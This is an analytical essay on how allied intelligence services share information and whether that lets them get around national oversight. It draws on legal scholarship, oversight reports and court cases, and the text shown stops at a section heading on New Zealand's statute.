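# Intelligence sharing between allies as a route around national oversight

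## How allied services exchange intelligence and who oversees them

Intelligence services collect and analyse information, much of it in secret, so that governments can judge threats and make decisions about defence and foreign policy. Nearly all of them also trade information with services in other countries. Practitioners call this regular cooperation "liaison". It ranges from meetings between officers posted in each other's capitals to permanent electronic links between headquarters.

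Each intelligence service works under the law of its own state, and a court, inspector, commission or parliamentary committee outside the service oversees its work. These overseers have no authority over foreign services, so when two services work together, each overseer can examine only its own state's service. Critics have long suspected that services use this limit to obtain through a partner what their own law would have denied them. The suspicion grew after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents on how closely Western services work together. Judging this suspicion requires knowing what the services share and who can examine the exchanges.

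### Why services share

No service can collect everything its government wants to know. One has satellites, another has linguists and knowledge of the local culture, and a third is near a useful communications cable. In *Tell Me Your Secrets and I'll Tell You Mine*, a study of New Zealand's law on intelligence sharing, Zerda (2025) identifies this shortage of capacity as the main motive for sharing and adds that partners can divide the work. The Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, allocate electronic surveillance partly by which member is closest to the source. States also face some outside pressure to share. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council called on them to warn each other of terrorist acts.

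Intelligence exchange between allies can be very unequal. New Zealand's security service, the NZSIS, receives around 170 foreign reports for every one it shares. Its signals agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), which intercepts electronic communications, receives 99. Zerda takes both figures from a 2016 independent review, and the GCSB cites the second in its *Comments to New Zealand Institute of International Affairs*. The figures are counts of reports, so a short tip counts as much as a long assessment. New Zealand is also a small state with unusually well-equipped allies, so the United States is unlikely to have the same ratio.

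Large services also depend on partners. Born, Leigh and Wills (2015), in *Making International Intelligence Cooperation Accountable*, a guide for overseers, cite an estimate that as much as 60% of what the CIA produced during the Cold War came from cooperating foreign services. They also quote a senior British counter-terrorism official, who stated in legal proceedings that foreign governments supply a significant proportion of what the UK services hold on terrorists and serious criminals. The CIA estimate is second-hand and the British statement gives no figure, but both suggest substantial reliance on foreign partners.

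Services rarely exchange one report for another. Born and colleagues describe the exchange as barter, in which a big service may give equipment, training or money in return for local surveillance or a site for a listening station. A small state may therefore contribute access to data rather than any knowledge of its own, and access is harder to supervise than a document. These relationships are also numerous. Zerda notes that Canada's security intelligence service had more than 250 sharing arrangements by 2005, and the head of France's foreign intelligence service put the number of its partners at over 200 in 2013.

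### Five forms of exchange

The forms of exchange differ in how much the supplying service can see of what its partner does with the material. It has the clearest view when it shares finished reports. An analyst evaluates the collected material, writes up the result, disguises the source and sends the text through a liaison officer or a secure link. The report may assess a country's politics, warn about an armed group or note where a particular suspect is travelling. The supplier does not see how the report is handled inside the partner's offices, but it knows exactly what it has disclosed and can refuse to disclose more.

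When a service shares raw data, meaning intercepted or acquired data that nobody has yet evaluated, it knows where the data came from and roughly how much there is, but not who is in it. The recipient finds that out later by searching the data in another country, and the results may include people whom neither service had in mind. Born and colleagues report that the Dutch overseer called the exchange of raw data a "far reaching" form of cooperation, one that requires close trust. The Five Eyes partners exchange raw data from cables and satellites. Services rarely share raw information from human sources, because the details could give the source away.

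CTIVD (2018), the Dutch committee that oversees the country's intelligence services, found that the civilian service, the AIVD, had standing relationships in which the parties exchanged unevaluated data "on a structural basis". The committee thought a minister should have authorised these relationships, but none had.

A service can also run a partner's selectors, which are search terms, such as phone numbers or email addresses, that pick communications out of a larger flow. Handing over a list of selectors is a kind of tasking, because it tells the partner's collection system what to look for. The best-documented case is Bad Aibling, a satellite interception station in Bavaria that the NSA passed to Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, in 2004. In Born and colleagues' reconstruction, the NSA supplied lists of thousands of selectors. The BND filtered them electronically to remove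 any that would break German law or harm German interests, then entered the rest into its collection systems alongside its own selectors. It also filtered the results before forwarding them to the NSA. In return, the NSA reportedly provided advanced surveillance and analysis technology.

This arrangement is weak because a phone number on the list may come without a name or a reason, and with thousands of entries the supplying service relies on its filter to catch those it should reject. The BND at least held the list, while a service that hands over raw data never learns the search terms. Such a service knows less than the BND did about what its partner is searching for, so the ranking of the forms of sharing is only rough.

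With direct access, a partner searches the database itself without making a request, and the service that filled the database does not decide on individual searches. The British government has acknowledged that its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, could search raw data gathered by the NSA in this way, according to Born and colleagues. They also cite testimony by a director of the French foreign intelligence service that Western services have direct access to joint databases. The owner of a database can log the terms and times of searches, but the log includes the reason for a search only if the system requires the searcher to give one.

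In a hosted system, one service controls equipment that another keeps on its premises and supplies with data. The host provides the building, power and connection, but may know very little about what the equipment is used to find. Born and colleagues write that a state hosting a whole facility is likewise not necessarily aware of the operations a foreign service conducts from it. They name Germany, the United Kingdom and Denmark among the states that have let the United States build or use interception sites. They also cite leaked documents that describe partner services tapping fibre-optic cables on their own soil, some with NSA equipment, and sending the data to the NSA. On a smaller scale, New Zealand's signals agency hosted a partner's system between 2012 and 2020.

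Actual relationships combine these forms. At Bad Aibling, an NSA team stayed on after 2004 with its own installation, while joint working groups collected and analysed data and the services exchanged selector lists. The resulting intelligence can also be mixed. A former head of the UK Security Service has said that readers of some signals intelligence seldom know which country's access produced it.

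Within each of the five forms, exchanges also differ in whether the recipient asked for the material and in what record they leave. Born and colleagues write that most sharing answers a request, but that close partners also send material unprompted because they know each other's interests. A service can be in a different legal position if it asked for the material (solicited material) than if the material arrived unrequested. A liaison officer's meeting produces a written report only if the officer writes one, and an unrecorded exchange leaves overseers little to inspect later. CTIVD (2018) listed the increasingly frequent exchange of personal data by word of mouth among the risks it saw in European cooperation.

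### The groupings and their agreements

Most liaison is bilateral. The main exception, now known as UKUSA, also began as a bilateral agreement on signals intelligence, which Britain and the United States signed in March 1946. The NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) dates Canada's entry to 1948 and Australia's and New Zealand's to 1956, and describes the agreement as still the foundation of British and American cooperation on signals intelligence. The agreement made sharing the default from the start. Each party would give the other all the communications intelligence it produced, "without request and as a matter of routine", according to the text quoted in Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*.

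Continental Europe has looser arrangements. The Club of Berne, a group of European domestic and security services, meets without a formal agreement and has its own secure network. It had 29 members when Born and colleagues wrote. Its offshoot, the Counter-Terrorism Group, dates from the months after September 2001, when the EU's justice and interior ministers asked the services to work together more closely. Later attacks in Europe sped up this cooperation. In a letter to parliament published in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official record, a Dutch minister said the group had built a shared database and a joint platform unusually quickly, and that this had helped thwart attacks. The minister cited no cases, and had reasons to praise a project in which the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence and security service, had taken the lead.

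When services share a database, they all add to and consult the same pool of material instead of sending it to one another. CTIVD concluded that services which store and process personal data together are jointly responsible for all of it, including the consequences of another member's unlawful act. It found that the Counter-Terrorism Group had put only a limited set of common safeguards in place. In the same investigation, it found better common safeguards in cooperation on signals intelligence.

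NATO and the European Union also have intelligence staffs, but the EU's analysis centre only writes assessments. The most sensitive material usually stays within small groups, because a secret is less safe when more people can read it.

Formal treaties play little part in intelligence sharing between allies. When services write down their terms, they usually use a memorandum of understanding, such as the one between the United States and Israel on signals intelligence. Zerda notes that no court will enforce these memoranda, or probably the multilateral agreements either, and that many bilateral arrangements are informal and unwritten. Most of the texts are secret. Britain and the United States agreed in 1946 to tell no third party that UKUSA existed, and released the documents only in 2010.

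Services keep to such arrangements because one that breaks its word can expect to receive less intelligence. Governments have also withheld intelligence for other purposes. According to Born and colleagues, the United States temporarily cut off intelligence cooperation with New Zealand to punish it for banning ships that carried nuclear weapons. Such a cutoff is a serious threat to a country that receives 99 or 170 reports for each one it gives.

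Larger allies have recently begun to worry about this dependence. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes US partners reassessing their intelligence needs and tending toward greater autonomy. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, is looking for new partnerships that would make the country less reliant on American data, according to Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026). This kind of autonomy means sharing with more partners rather than sharing less.

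### The third-party rule

Almost all of these relationships follow the third-party rule, also called originator control. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, in *Surveillance by intelligence services*, calls it the dominant principle of international cooperation and describes two restrictions. A service that receives intelligence may not pass it to a third party or use it for any purpose other than the one it was shared for. Only the originator, the service that first supplied the material, can lift either restriction.

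Services have practical reasons for the rule. A report can expose an informant inside a terrorist group or reveal what a satellite can see, and every additional reader raises that risk. The service that supplied the report may accept the risk with a partner it knows but not with that partner's other allies. It also has reason to care how the information is used. In 2002 US authorities relied on information from Canadian police when they sent Maher Arar, an innocent Canadian citizen, to Syria, where military intelligence tortured him. A service that cannot control what happens to its information may be held responsible for the result. Without some assurance about who will see their information and how it will be used, services would share less, which is why the EU agency describes the rule as a core element of trust.

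The supplier has to attach the rule as a condition, and suppliers sometimes forget. A commentary in about:intel on the Dutch exchange of unevaluated data reports that both the civilian and the military service structurally failed to set the condition. The supplier also cannot easily check compliance. If a partner quietly passes the material to another service, known as an onward transfer, the supplier finds out only if the partner admits it or it later comes to light by accident.

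Under the third-party rule, a service that receives intelligence from an ally may not pass it on without the ally's consent. Between services, this protects the originator's secrets and may also protect the people named in them. Whether the rule also binds overseers is disputed.

### National limits and the bodies that enforce them

Most laws that restrict intelligence services give the strongest protection to the state's own citizens and to people on its territory. A service typically needs a warrant for a named person or a stated purpose to intercept their communications, and some services are not allowed to target them at all. Foreigners abroad get much less protection, so the same person can have strong protection from one member of an alliance and almost none from another. For example, the NSA treats a German in Munich as a foreigner abroad.

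Oversight is often divided in the same way. When the EU agency surveyed the field, an independent committee in Germany could at any time check the intelligence service's transfers of data from surveillance of foreigners abroad. A separate law protects communications with one end in Germany. The same service reported its transfers of data from strategic surveillance under that law once a month to the G 10 Commission, which approves such surveillance, and every six months to a parliamentary panel.

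Different kinds of overseers step in at different stages. Judges may have to approve an intrusive measure before it starts, and courts may rule on it years later if someone brings a case. Inspectors such as New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security go into the service and examine files. Standing commissions of experts, like the Dutch CTIVD, do similar work and publish what they can. Parliamentary committees hold hearings, and parliaments pass the laws and approve the budgets. Ministers and heads of service also supervise liaison and often approve new partners, but because they direct the work as well, Born and colleagues call their role control rather than oversight.

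Some kinds of oversight body are better able to oversee foreign sharing than others. Zerda examined the two bodies that oversee New Zealand's services under its 2017 intelligence law and judged that only the Inspector-General could do this effectively. No kind of oversight body can follow information abroad.

### Five services and ten links

In 2018 the intelligence oversight bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland issued a joint statement, published in Norway by the parliamentary oversight committee (EOS-utvalget, 2018). They called their mandates "strictly national" and warned of an "oversight gap". Ideally, they wrote, one body's authority would begin where another's ends, but national laws on data exchange may not meet that standard.

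A hypothetical alliance illustrates the size of the gap in oversight. If five services, A to E, each exchange intelligence with the other four, there are ten bilateral links (5 × 4 ÷ 2). A's overseer can examine at most A's side of four of these links: what A sent, what A received and what A did with it. The overseer cannot examine how B collected the material it sent or what B later did with A's material. It also cannot examine any of the six links among B, C, D and E.

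The visibility gap, the part of the joint activity that a given overseer cannot see, widens as the group grows. A group of *n* services has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, and each overseer cannot see (*n* − 2)/*n* of them. For five services, that share is 60%. If the 29 members of the Club of Berne all dealt with each other in pairs, there would be 406 links, and each overseer would be unable to see 93% of them. Many of those links would not concern that overseer. A Norwegian overseer, for example, has no particular reason to follow what Portugal shares with Greece unless the information came from Norway or concerns a Norwegian.

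That exception matters most when information passes through several services. Suppose service A sends a report to B, B passes it to C, and C passes it to D. Each service's overseer can see only the transfers that service sent or received, so none can see all three. The overseers of B and C could reconstruct the whole chain by comparing files, but CTIVD's *Joint Statement* (2018) records that the five European oversight bodies shared no classified data in the three years they met to compare methods and findings.

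The third-party rule should shorten the gap. If B asks A for permission before passing the report to C, the request goes into A's files, where A's overseer can find it. The model therefore overstates the gap where services follow the rule and keep written records. Because it assumes that each overseer can see its own service's side of the exchange in full, it understates the gap where an overseer may not open its service's partner files. The model does not fit a shared database, which has no links to count. Services deposit and search for material there, and each overseer can trace at most its own service's deposits and searches.

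## The argument that sharing lets services escape national limits

Intelligence sharing is widely thought to weaken the laws that restrict each service at home. Deeks (2016) argues against this view in *Intelligence Communities, Peer Constraints, and the Law* but acknowledges that it is the conventional wisdom. Critics say sharing allows circumvention, in which a service obtains through a partner what national limits would have forbidden it to collect or required a warrant to collect. Circumvention can be deliberate or unintentional.

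The legal scholar Elizabeth Sepper made this argument at length in *Democracy, Human Rights, and Intelligence Sharing*, a 2010 article in the Texas International Law Journal. Almost all legal restrictions on intelligence services, such as bans on intercepting citizens' communications, concern activity at home. Statutes generally don't specify which foreign services an agency may deal with or on what terms, so agencies decide this themselves through secret agreements and professional custom. Sepper accepts that custom has some force, because a service with a bad reputation receives less from its partners. But partners punish only conduct that offends their own interests or principles. If two services gain from reading someone's messages without a warrant, neither has much reason to punish the other.

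*Minimum safeguards on intelligence sharing required under international human rights law* (2018), which the campaign group Privacy International wrote for the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate, reports that most countries have no legislation on intelligence sharing. The group found no state that required an independent body to authorise decisions to share, either in general or in particular circumstances. Campaigners have an interest in a bleak result, but the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights also wrote in 2018 that legislation had failed to put sharing on a proper footing "with very few exceptions". New Zealand does regulate sharing, through provisions in its 2017 intelligence law.

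Sharing could let services escape national limits in four ways, of which only the first requires bad faith. Services could deliberately watch each other's citizens and exchange the results. They could receive material on their own citizens without planning to. They could send data collected under strict rules to a partner with looser ones. They could also divide an operation among several states so that nobody judges the whole operation.

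An invented case shows how each would work. Lena is a citizen of state A, lives there and organises protests against an arms fair. A's intelligence service suspects that some of the protesters plan to break in. It needs a warrant to read Lena's messages, but it lacks the evidence of her personal involvement that the judge will want. State B, an ally, protects its own citizens in the same way but lets its service intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant.

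### Deliberate exchange

Country A's intelligence service asks country B's to watch Lena, a citizen of A. B's law treats her as a foreigner abroad, so B's service intercepts her messages and sends A's service a report. Some months later, A's service does the same for B's, watching a citizen of B and reporting back. Both services have obeyed the rule against spying on their own citizens without a warrant, but each has a report on one of its own citizens.

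Zerda describes the same exchange in the abstract and cites a 2011 chapter by the legal scholar Craig Forcese for the allegation that the Five Eyes have used their network in this way. Canada's signals agency denies it. Zerda considers the truth unclear and gives the denial little weight, since intelligence agencies would deny it whether or not it were true.

Sepper goes further, citing reports that the Five Eyes agencies purposely exchange surveillance of each other's citizens in violation of domestic statutes. Much of the support for this claim is secondhand and comes from former insiders. For instance, several GCHQ officials said partner services were targeting peaceful political groups and distributing information about them.

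George Tenet, then the head of US intelligence, reportedly suggested at a meeting of the Five Eyes intelligence chiefs that a country barred from tapping its own citizens' phones could rely on another country to listen and then send a thorough report. As long as the report left out the raw intercept, "the letter of various privacy laws would stay intact". The journalist Ron Suskind paraphrased Tenet's remark in a 2006 book, which Sepper quotes. If Suskind's account is accurate, Tenet recommended the loophole to allies, but this is not evidence that any of them took the advice.

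An agency that spies on an ally's behalf does not have to receive the same favour in return. Sepper also reports that Canada's signals agency intercepted the communications of members of Margaret Thatcher's cabinet for GCHQ, which considered the job too politically sensitive to do itself. The Canadians worked from their High Commission in London and gave GCHQ the results.

A state can also let a foreign service work on its territory. According to Sepper, Norway allowed the CIA to investigate people on Norwegian soil outside the normal review procedures and with little or no Norwegian control. The European Parliament objected to such arrangements in its 2001 resolution on ECHELON, an interception network run by the Five Eyes. It reasoned that the principle of legality would become "a dead letter" if states could escape human rights law by hosting services with less stringent rules.

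In another of Sepper's examples, Germany's BND reportedly used a joint counter-terrorism centre in Paris to read information from German police forces that German law would have barred it from seeing at home.

In a deliberate exchange, A's service has to ask for Lena's messages, so an overseer could look for the request. A ban on soliciting what a service may not collect itself would make that request unlawful. However, if B's service knows that A is worried about the arms fair, it may send the report on Lena without being asked.

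### Unplanned receipt

Suppose instead that B's service has never heard of the arms fair. It is investigating a smuggler and finds messages to him from Lena about hiring a van. B's analyst notices that she lives in A and includes her messages in the next routine report. A's service now has correspondence that it could not have intercepted without a warrant, although nobody in either service has tried to evade the rules.

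Zerda, drawing on Forcese, thinks services probably receive intelligence on their own citizens in the ordinary course of sharing. In Zerda's view, if domestic law would have blocked or hindered the collection, the service has bypassed that law's protection, whether or not it intended to. Services that receive far more than they share, as New Zealand's do, could easily do this by accident.

The problem is harder when B shares raw data instead of reports. A report on Lena names her, so an official in A can recognise it as material on a citizen and set it aside. If B hands over everything it collected from a cable, her messages may go unnoticed among millions of others. Privacy International doubts that a restriction on watching one's own citizens can meaningfully apply to data that another state acquired in bulk.

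A's service will probably not know how B obtained the messages either. Services guard their sources closely, and the Dutch overseer CTIVD, cited by Born and colleagues, observes that they do not usually ask each other about the source or method behind shared data. B may have used a technique that A's law prohibits altogether.

Zerda asks what a service should do with such material, especially if it bears on national security. A's service could delete Lena's messages and perhaps lose its only warning of a break-in. It could use them, but then the warrant requirement would not have protected her. Or it could use them as evidence to ask a judge for a warrant to collect more. That would restore judicial review, but the evidence would come from surveillance that no judge in A had approved. Officials acting in good faith could defend any of these choices.

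### Sending data to a partner with looser rules

This time A's service has gathered enough evidence of its own, and a judge grants a three-month warrant that covers only the suspected break-in and requires the service to delete anything irrelevant. The service complies. It also sends B a copy of the messages because a company from B is exhibiting at the fair. B's law sets no such conditions for a foreigner's data. Two years later B's service searches the messages in an unrelated inquiry into one of Lena's friends, and border officers question her when she arrives on holiday.

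A's service sent the messages to protect people, and B's service followed its own law. The judge's conditions bound only A's service, so they had no effect on the copy in B. A's service could have attached conditions of its own, but it could not easily have checked whether B followed them. Many services do not routinely destroy what they hold. If a more repressive government later took power in B, it would inherit the file on Lena. Born and colleagues think states can do little about that risk except through diplomacy.

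The consequences can be much worse than questions at an airport. The United States has treated its campaign against al-Qaeda as a war without geographical limits, while many of its allies treat terrorism as a matter for criminal law. An ally might therefore share a suspect's phone number that it collected for surveillance, and the United States might use it to locate the suspect for a drone strike. Born and colleagues report that German politicians feared this, and that Germany apparently tightened its conditions for sharing personal data with US services as a result. This suggests that sending services can react when they see the danger, although they still depend on the partner to respect the conditions.

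Information can also come back to the sender. In the case of Maher Arar, Canadian police passed inaccurate material to the United States without attaching appropriate conditions. Born and colleagues write that some information from Arar's detention in Syria then reached the same police, who used it as the basis for a search warrant against him.

The word "escape" fits deliberate exchange better than it fits sending, because A's service gains nothing from B's later search unless B sends the results back. Either way, Lena loses a protection the judge gave her and has no obvious way to restore it.

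### Divided responsibility

In the last version a third ally, C, joins the work. A's service draws up a list of 3,000 selectors, all phone numbers of foreign activists. B's service searches for those numbers in the traffic on a cable that crosses its territory. C's service analyses the results, draws a map of who calls whom and puts it in a database that all three services can search. Lena calls several of the activists every week, so she appears near the centre of the map.

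Each overseer then reviews its own state's part. A's overseer confirms that every number on the list belonged to a foreigner abroad. B's overseer finds that the service targeted no citizen of B, and C's overseer finds that analysts worked on lawfully received material and singled out nobody in C. All three are right, but none of them has asked whether a judge in A would have allowed anyone to map Lena's contacts. A's overseer might come across the question if A's service later looked her up in the database, but that search would be one of a great many.

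Sepper describes ECHELON in similar terms. Each partner submitted a list of keywords, and stations around the world collected the communications that contained them and sent the results to whichever agency had asked. The collecting agency therefore did not necessarily know what its own stations were gathering. Sepper relies here on the New Zealand journalist Nicky Hager, who wrote that allied agencies used New Zealand's stations for automatic collection without New Zealand knowing what they were intercepting. The account is old and comes from outside the agencies, but the BND's work with the NSA's selector lists at Bad Aibling followed the same basic design.

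Privacy International quotes the UN Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, who says overseers in both the sending and the receiving state face this difficulty. Privacy International proposes that both states share responsibility for the data from collection to final use. In principle, Lena would then have a claim against both governments, but her overseer in A would still have no right to inspect files in B.

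More honesty from the three services would not help much, because even if they answered every question truthfully, their overseers would still have examined three separate pieces, each lawful on its own.

### What the argument has to establish

The four versions of Lena's case depend on assumptions about the law. To show that circumvention has happened in practice, proponents need to establish that national limits would have barred or restricted the service's own collection of the partner's material, and that no equivalent rule applied when the service received it.

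Much shared intelligence does not help a service escape national limits, because the service could lawfully have collected it itself. If A's service receives a report on a foreign general whose communications it could have intercepted without a warrant, the partner has only saved it some work. Lena's case is different because A's service would have needed a judge's approval. Even if the judge would have agreed, the service has skipped the step at which someone outside it could have refused.

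Whether sharing let services escape British limits depends on exactly what those limits were. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, describes the rules on bulk interception that Britain had at the time. Warrants named no individuals and targeted "external" communications, those with at least one end outside the British Islands (the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man). But the law also allowed GCHQ to pick up messages between two people in Britain as "by-catch" when these travelled along the same cables, so holding a Londoner's message did not in itself breach a limit. A stricter rule applied to searching the collected material. An analyst could not use a selector to look for the communications of someone known to be in the British Islands unless a government minister had personally authorised it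 as necessary and proportionate.

Suppose the NSA searched its own data for a person in London and sent GCHQ the result. GCHQ would then have information that it would have needed a minister's personal approval to obtain on its own. If the NSA instead sent the same data unsearched, GCHQ might receive no more than it could have intercepted itself. Whether GCHQ had escaped a limit would then depend on whether its analysts needed the minister's approval before searching the NSA's data for that person.

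A state can regulate intelligence after receiving it from an ally in several ways. Its law might require a warrant before anyone searches the material, or internal rules might require officials to delete reports on citizens. Privacy International's survey is only partial evidence on whether such rules exist, because a state that lets its service receive data without independent approval may still regulate what the service does with it. In a 2018 ruling in the British case, quoted by Privacy International, the European Court of Human Rights warned that states with unlimited discretion to request intercepted material "could easily circumvent" their human rights obligations. The court required domestic law to set limits.

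Data that a service sends abroad arrives at the partner, so the relevant evidence is what conditions the sender attached and whether the partner followed them. If services divide an operation between them, someone would have to find the point at which a service used the combined result and ask whether any overseer could examine that result at that point.

### The shortage of proven swaps

The argument is weakest in its evidence for deliberate exchange. Few proven cases support the accusation, which critics have made for decades. Suskind paraphrases Tenet's remark, Sepper relies on reports of what agencies did, and Zerda leaves the allegation open.

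The usual reply, which Sepper makes, is that an oversight committee cannot restrain an arrangement it does not know exists. Sepper gives examples of services that concealed their cooperation even from their own governments. In 1954 the head of Danish intelligence approved American reconnaissance flights over Denmark, which diplomats could not have cleared, and then covered them up. Lithuania's security service allowed the CIA to run a secret prison without telling the president or the prime minister. When a committee of the US House of Representatives investigated ECHELON, it could not get all the information it wanted because foreign partners were involved.

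These examples make concealed swapping more plausible, since services have hidden things at least as explosive, but they do not show that it happened. An outsider would expect to see few proven swaps whether services hid them well or rarely made them. Motives may also have changed. Born and colleagues think some services may have been drawn to partners with lower legal standards, for example to outsource coercive interrogation, but that public exposure has made this less likely.

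The shortage of proven swaps weakens the rest of the argument much less. Unplanned receipt, sending and divided responsibility follow from ordinary features of liaison, such as large volumes of traffic and different laws in different states. It remains uncertain how often they affect people whom national limits protect, and how often rules applied on arrival cover the material. Finding out requires access to the services' files.

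## The argument that law and partners keep sharing within bounds

Governments accused of using intelligence sharing to avoid national oversight reply that no state can collect all the intelligence it needs, and that their own rules already forbid the abuses critics describe. Some legal scholars go further and argue that sharing sometimes tightens the limits on a service. Each service brings its own country's law to a joint operation, they say, so a strict partner can make a less restricted one behave better.

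### The governments' case

France argued that intelligence sharing is necessary when it intervened in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* at the European Court of Human Rights. It said that threats increasingly cross borders and that states have to identify suspects before they act. It also said that intelligence services have little ability to operate abroad, so none could do its job without a community of partners.

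France also argued that a state interferes with someone's privacy when it obtains information from a partner, not when the partner intercepts it, even if the partner did so at the state's request. On this view, the receiving state is not responsible for the interception, but its law must still justify obtaining the material.

The French government was also concerned about trust. A state decides whether to send data largely by judging how reliable the recipient is. France therefore argued that any safeguards for shared material have to respect the third-party rule, or states might refuse to send it.

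A 2026 dispute shows that the risk is real. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, told parliament that North Korea was suspected of enriching uranium in Kusong. Washington protested that Chung had disclosed sensitive American intelligence without permission, and it partly restricted South Korea's access to satellite intelligence on the North, according to Al Arabiya's *US limits intel sharing on North Korea over Seoul comments* (2026). South Korea's military said its readiness had not suffered, but The Korea Times' *US restricts intelligence-sharing with S. Korea on N. Korea's nuclear facilities* (2026) describes concern about a gap in surveillance of the North.

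Chung's remarks became public, so the case supports France's warning about publication, but it is weaker evidence about overseers who read files in secret. Intelligence relationships can also survive disclosure. Deeks recounts that a British court made the government release seven paragraphs about the alleged mistreatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The government had warned that the American reaction to the release would badly damage British interests, but the two countries still share intelligence.

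Britain also argued in the Strasbourg case that its services often might not know whether a partner had obtained a communication by interception, and that there was no good reason to treat intercepted material differently from what informants or hidden microphones produce. The court replied that the same standards should therefore cover any material that could be the product of interception.

### Rules against asking a partner

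The governments' best answer to the accusation of deliberate swaps is that their rules prohibit them. Under section 2.12 of Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order that governs US intelligence agencies, no agency may "participate in or request any person to undertake activities forbidden by this order". An agency therefore may not ask an ally to carry out surveillance that the order bars the agency from doing itself. The NSA describes its own policy more broadly, saying it does not ask foreign partners to do anything that the US government would be legally prohibited from doing itself.

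Other countries have similar rules or make similar assurances. Britain's code on requests to partners forbids deliberately circumventing its warrant rules. Officials of Canada's security intelligence service have said it would be inappropriate to ask the United States to intercept a Canadian's communications as they crossed American territory. The legal scholar Craig Forcese adds that such a request would probably anger the bodies that review the service. In 2013 the British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee concluded that GCHQ had not circumvented British law by obtaining the contents of private communications through the NSA's PRISM programme. That finding is stronger evidence than an agency's denial, but it covers only one programme.

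Section 2.12 has three gaps. The largest is that it bars agencies from taking part in forbidden activities or requesting them, but not from receiving the results. If an ally sends a report on an American without being asked, nobody has made a forbidden request. The British government told the Strasbourg court that it was "implausible and rare" for intercepted material to arrive unsolicited, and the court left such material out of its examination. Born and colleagues, by contrast, report that close partners do send material unprompted. A network of European human rights institutions told the court that the distinction between solicited and unsolicited material was breaking down. When partners exchange large volumes of raw data automatically, it is hard to check whether a delivery stays within the original request.

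The word "forbidden" is also ambiguous. Surveillance laws often permit an intrusive measure once a judge or senior official has approved it. The quoted sentence does not make clear whether an agency that asks an ally to take such a measure without that approval is requesting something forbidden or only skipping a procedural step. The rule is in an executive order, so a president can change it without Congress.

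A rule can deal with unrequested material by restricting its use. New Zealand's ministerial policy statement of March 2025, which Zerda describes, forbids the country's services from requesting or using intelligence if they see a real risk that it came from torture or another serious human rights breach. If such intelligence arrives unrequested, they may use it only when necessary to prevent death, significant injury or a threat to critical national infrastructure. The policy therefore covers unrequested intelligence from the worst abuses, but it probably does not cover a partner's lawful interception of a New Zealander's email, which is the more common worry about circumvention.

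### How partners restrain each other

Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that intelligence services also face "peer constraints", limits beyond those their own state imposes. If an ally's law lets the ally help the CIA only on certain conditions, the CIA has to accept them or do without the help, even though that law doesn't bind the agency. Deeks compares the conditions to a price one service pays for another's cooperation.

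Services sometimes write these conditions down. Snowden leaked a memorandum under which the NSA shares signals intelligence with its Israeli counterpart. The Israeli unit must handle the data according to US law and may not deliberately target Americans who appear in it. It must also destroy any communications it finds to or from US officials. These terms are meant to keep data from losing its legal protection when it goes to a partner with looser rules, but they depend on the Israeli unit to police itself.

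More often, a service attaches conditions to a particular piece of intelligence. Before September 2001, when British intelligence might help the United States capture a suspect and bring him to trial, British services sought assurances to reduce the risk that the Americans would kill or execute him. They did so even for Osama bin Laden. German officials gave the Americans the phone number of a German citizen in Pakistan and the address of a café he visited, and the United States reportedly used the information to kill him with a drone. Germany's interior ministry then told its domestic service to stop supplying information that could locate German citizens for such strikes. German services now allow the Americans to use other information about suspects only for arrests.

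A partner can also refuse or object. Britain has restricted American use of its airbases and airspace for renditions, the transfer of suspects between countries outside normal legal procedures. The Intelligence and Security Committee reported that the Americans dropped some planned renditions after the British Security Service expressed concern.

Fear of the courts can also make an ally's lawyers cautious, and their caution can limit what the United States receives even when no court has ruled against anyone. Noor Khan sued the British government over drone strikes in Pakistan and lost, but the case made intelligence officers fear that judges might punish them for following government orders to share information with the United States.

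Officers sometimes restrain a partner's conduct during operations. British intelligence officers had instructions that if they saw mistreatment in a partner's interrogation, they should ask for it to stop, state their concerns, leave and report it. In 2003 one officer persuaded the Americans to let a detainee contact his family. A later British inquiry questioned whether the services had raised allegations of mistreatment forcefully enough and sought adequate assurances.

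Governments can also criticise a partner in public. After Snowden's leaks, the leaders of Germany and Brazil protested that the NSA had listened to their calls. In January 2014, President Obama announced that the United States would stop monitoring the heads of state and government of close allies unless it had a compelling national security reason. The promise did not cover those countries' citizens.

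Deeks thinks partners have some advantages over official overseers. They understand the technology, may be present during the operation, can withhold something the other service wants, and have no public audience to impress. But most of Deeks's examples concern killing, detention and interrogation, whereas most accusations of circumvention are about electronic surveillance. Deeks accepts that partners are unlikely to have much effect on how much the United States collects electronically. They are more likely to prevent outright abuse or restrict what the Americans do with shared information.

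### Allies as a check on a secretive government

*Secrecy Surrogates* (Deeks, 2020) extends the argument from services to governments. A president can use secrecy to hide illegal acts, poor decisions or bad intelligence. Congressional committees, courts and whistleblowers are supposed to prevent this, but committees lack strong incentives, judges defer to the government and whistleblowers risk retaliation. Deeks proposes that foreign allies, along with technology companies and state and local governments, can make up for some of these weaknesses. Allies have their own intelligence and expertise, so they can dispute an American assessment and demand better evidence without revealing secrets to the public.

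This kind of check may have become more important since then. In *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, Banco and Landay (2026) report that the flow of intelligence to Congress on Iran and other threats has slowed and sometimes stopped during President Trump's second term. They cite eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. An ally working with a US agency could now know things about an operation that a congressional committee does not.

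An ally is a poor substitute for an oversight committee, though, because it answers to its own voters and sees only the operations it takes part in. Deeks also acknowledges that allies can restrain the US government only while it needs their cooperation.

### New Zealand's statute

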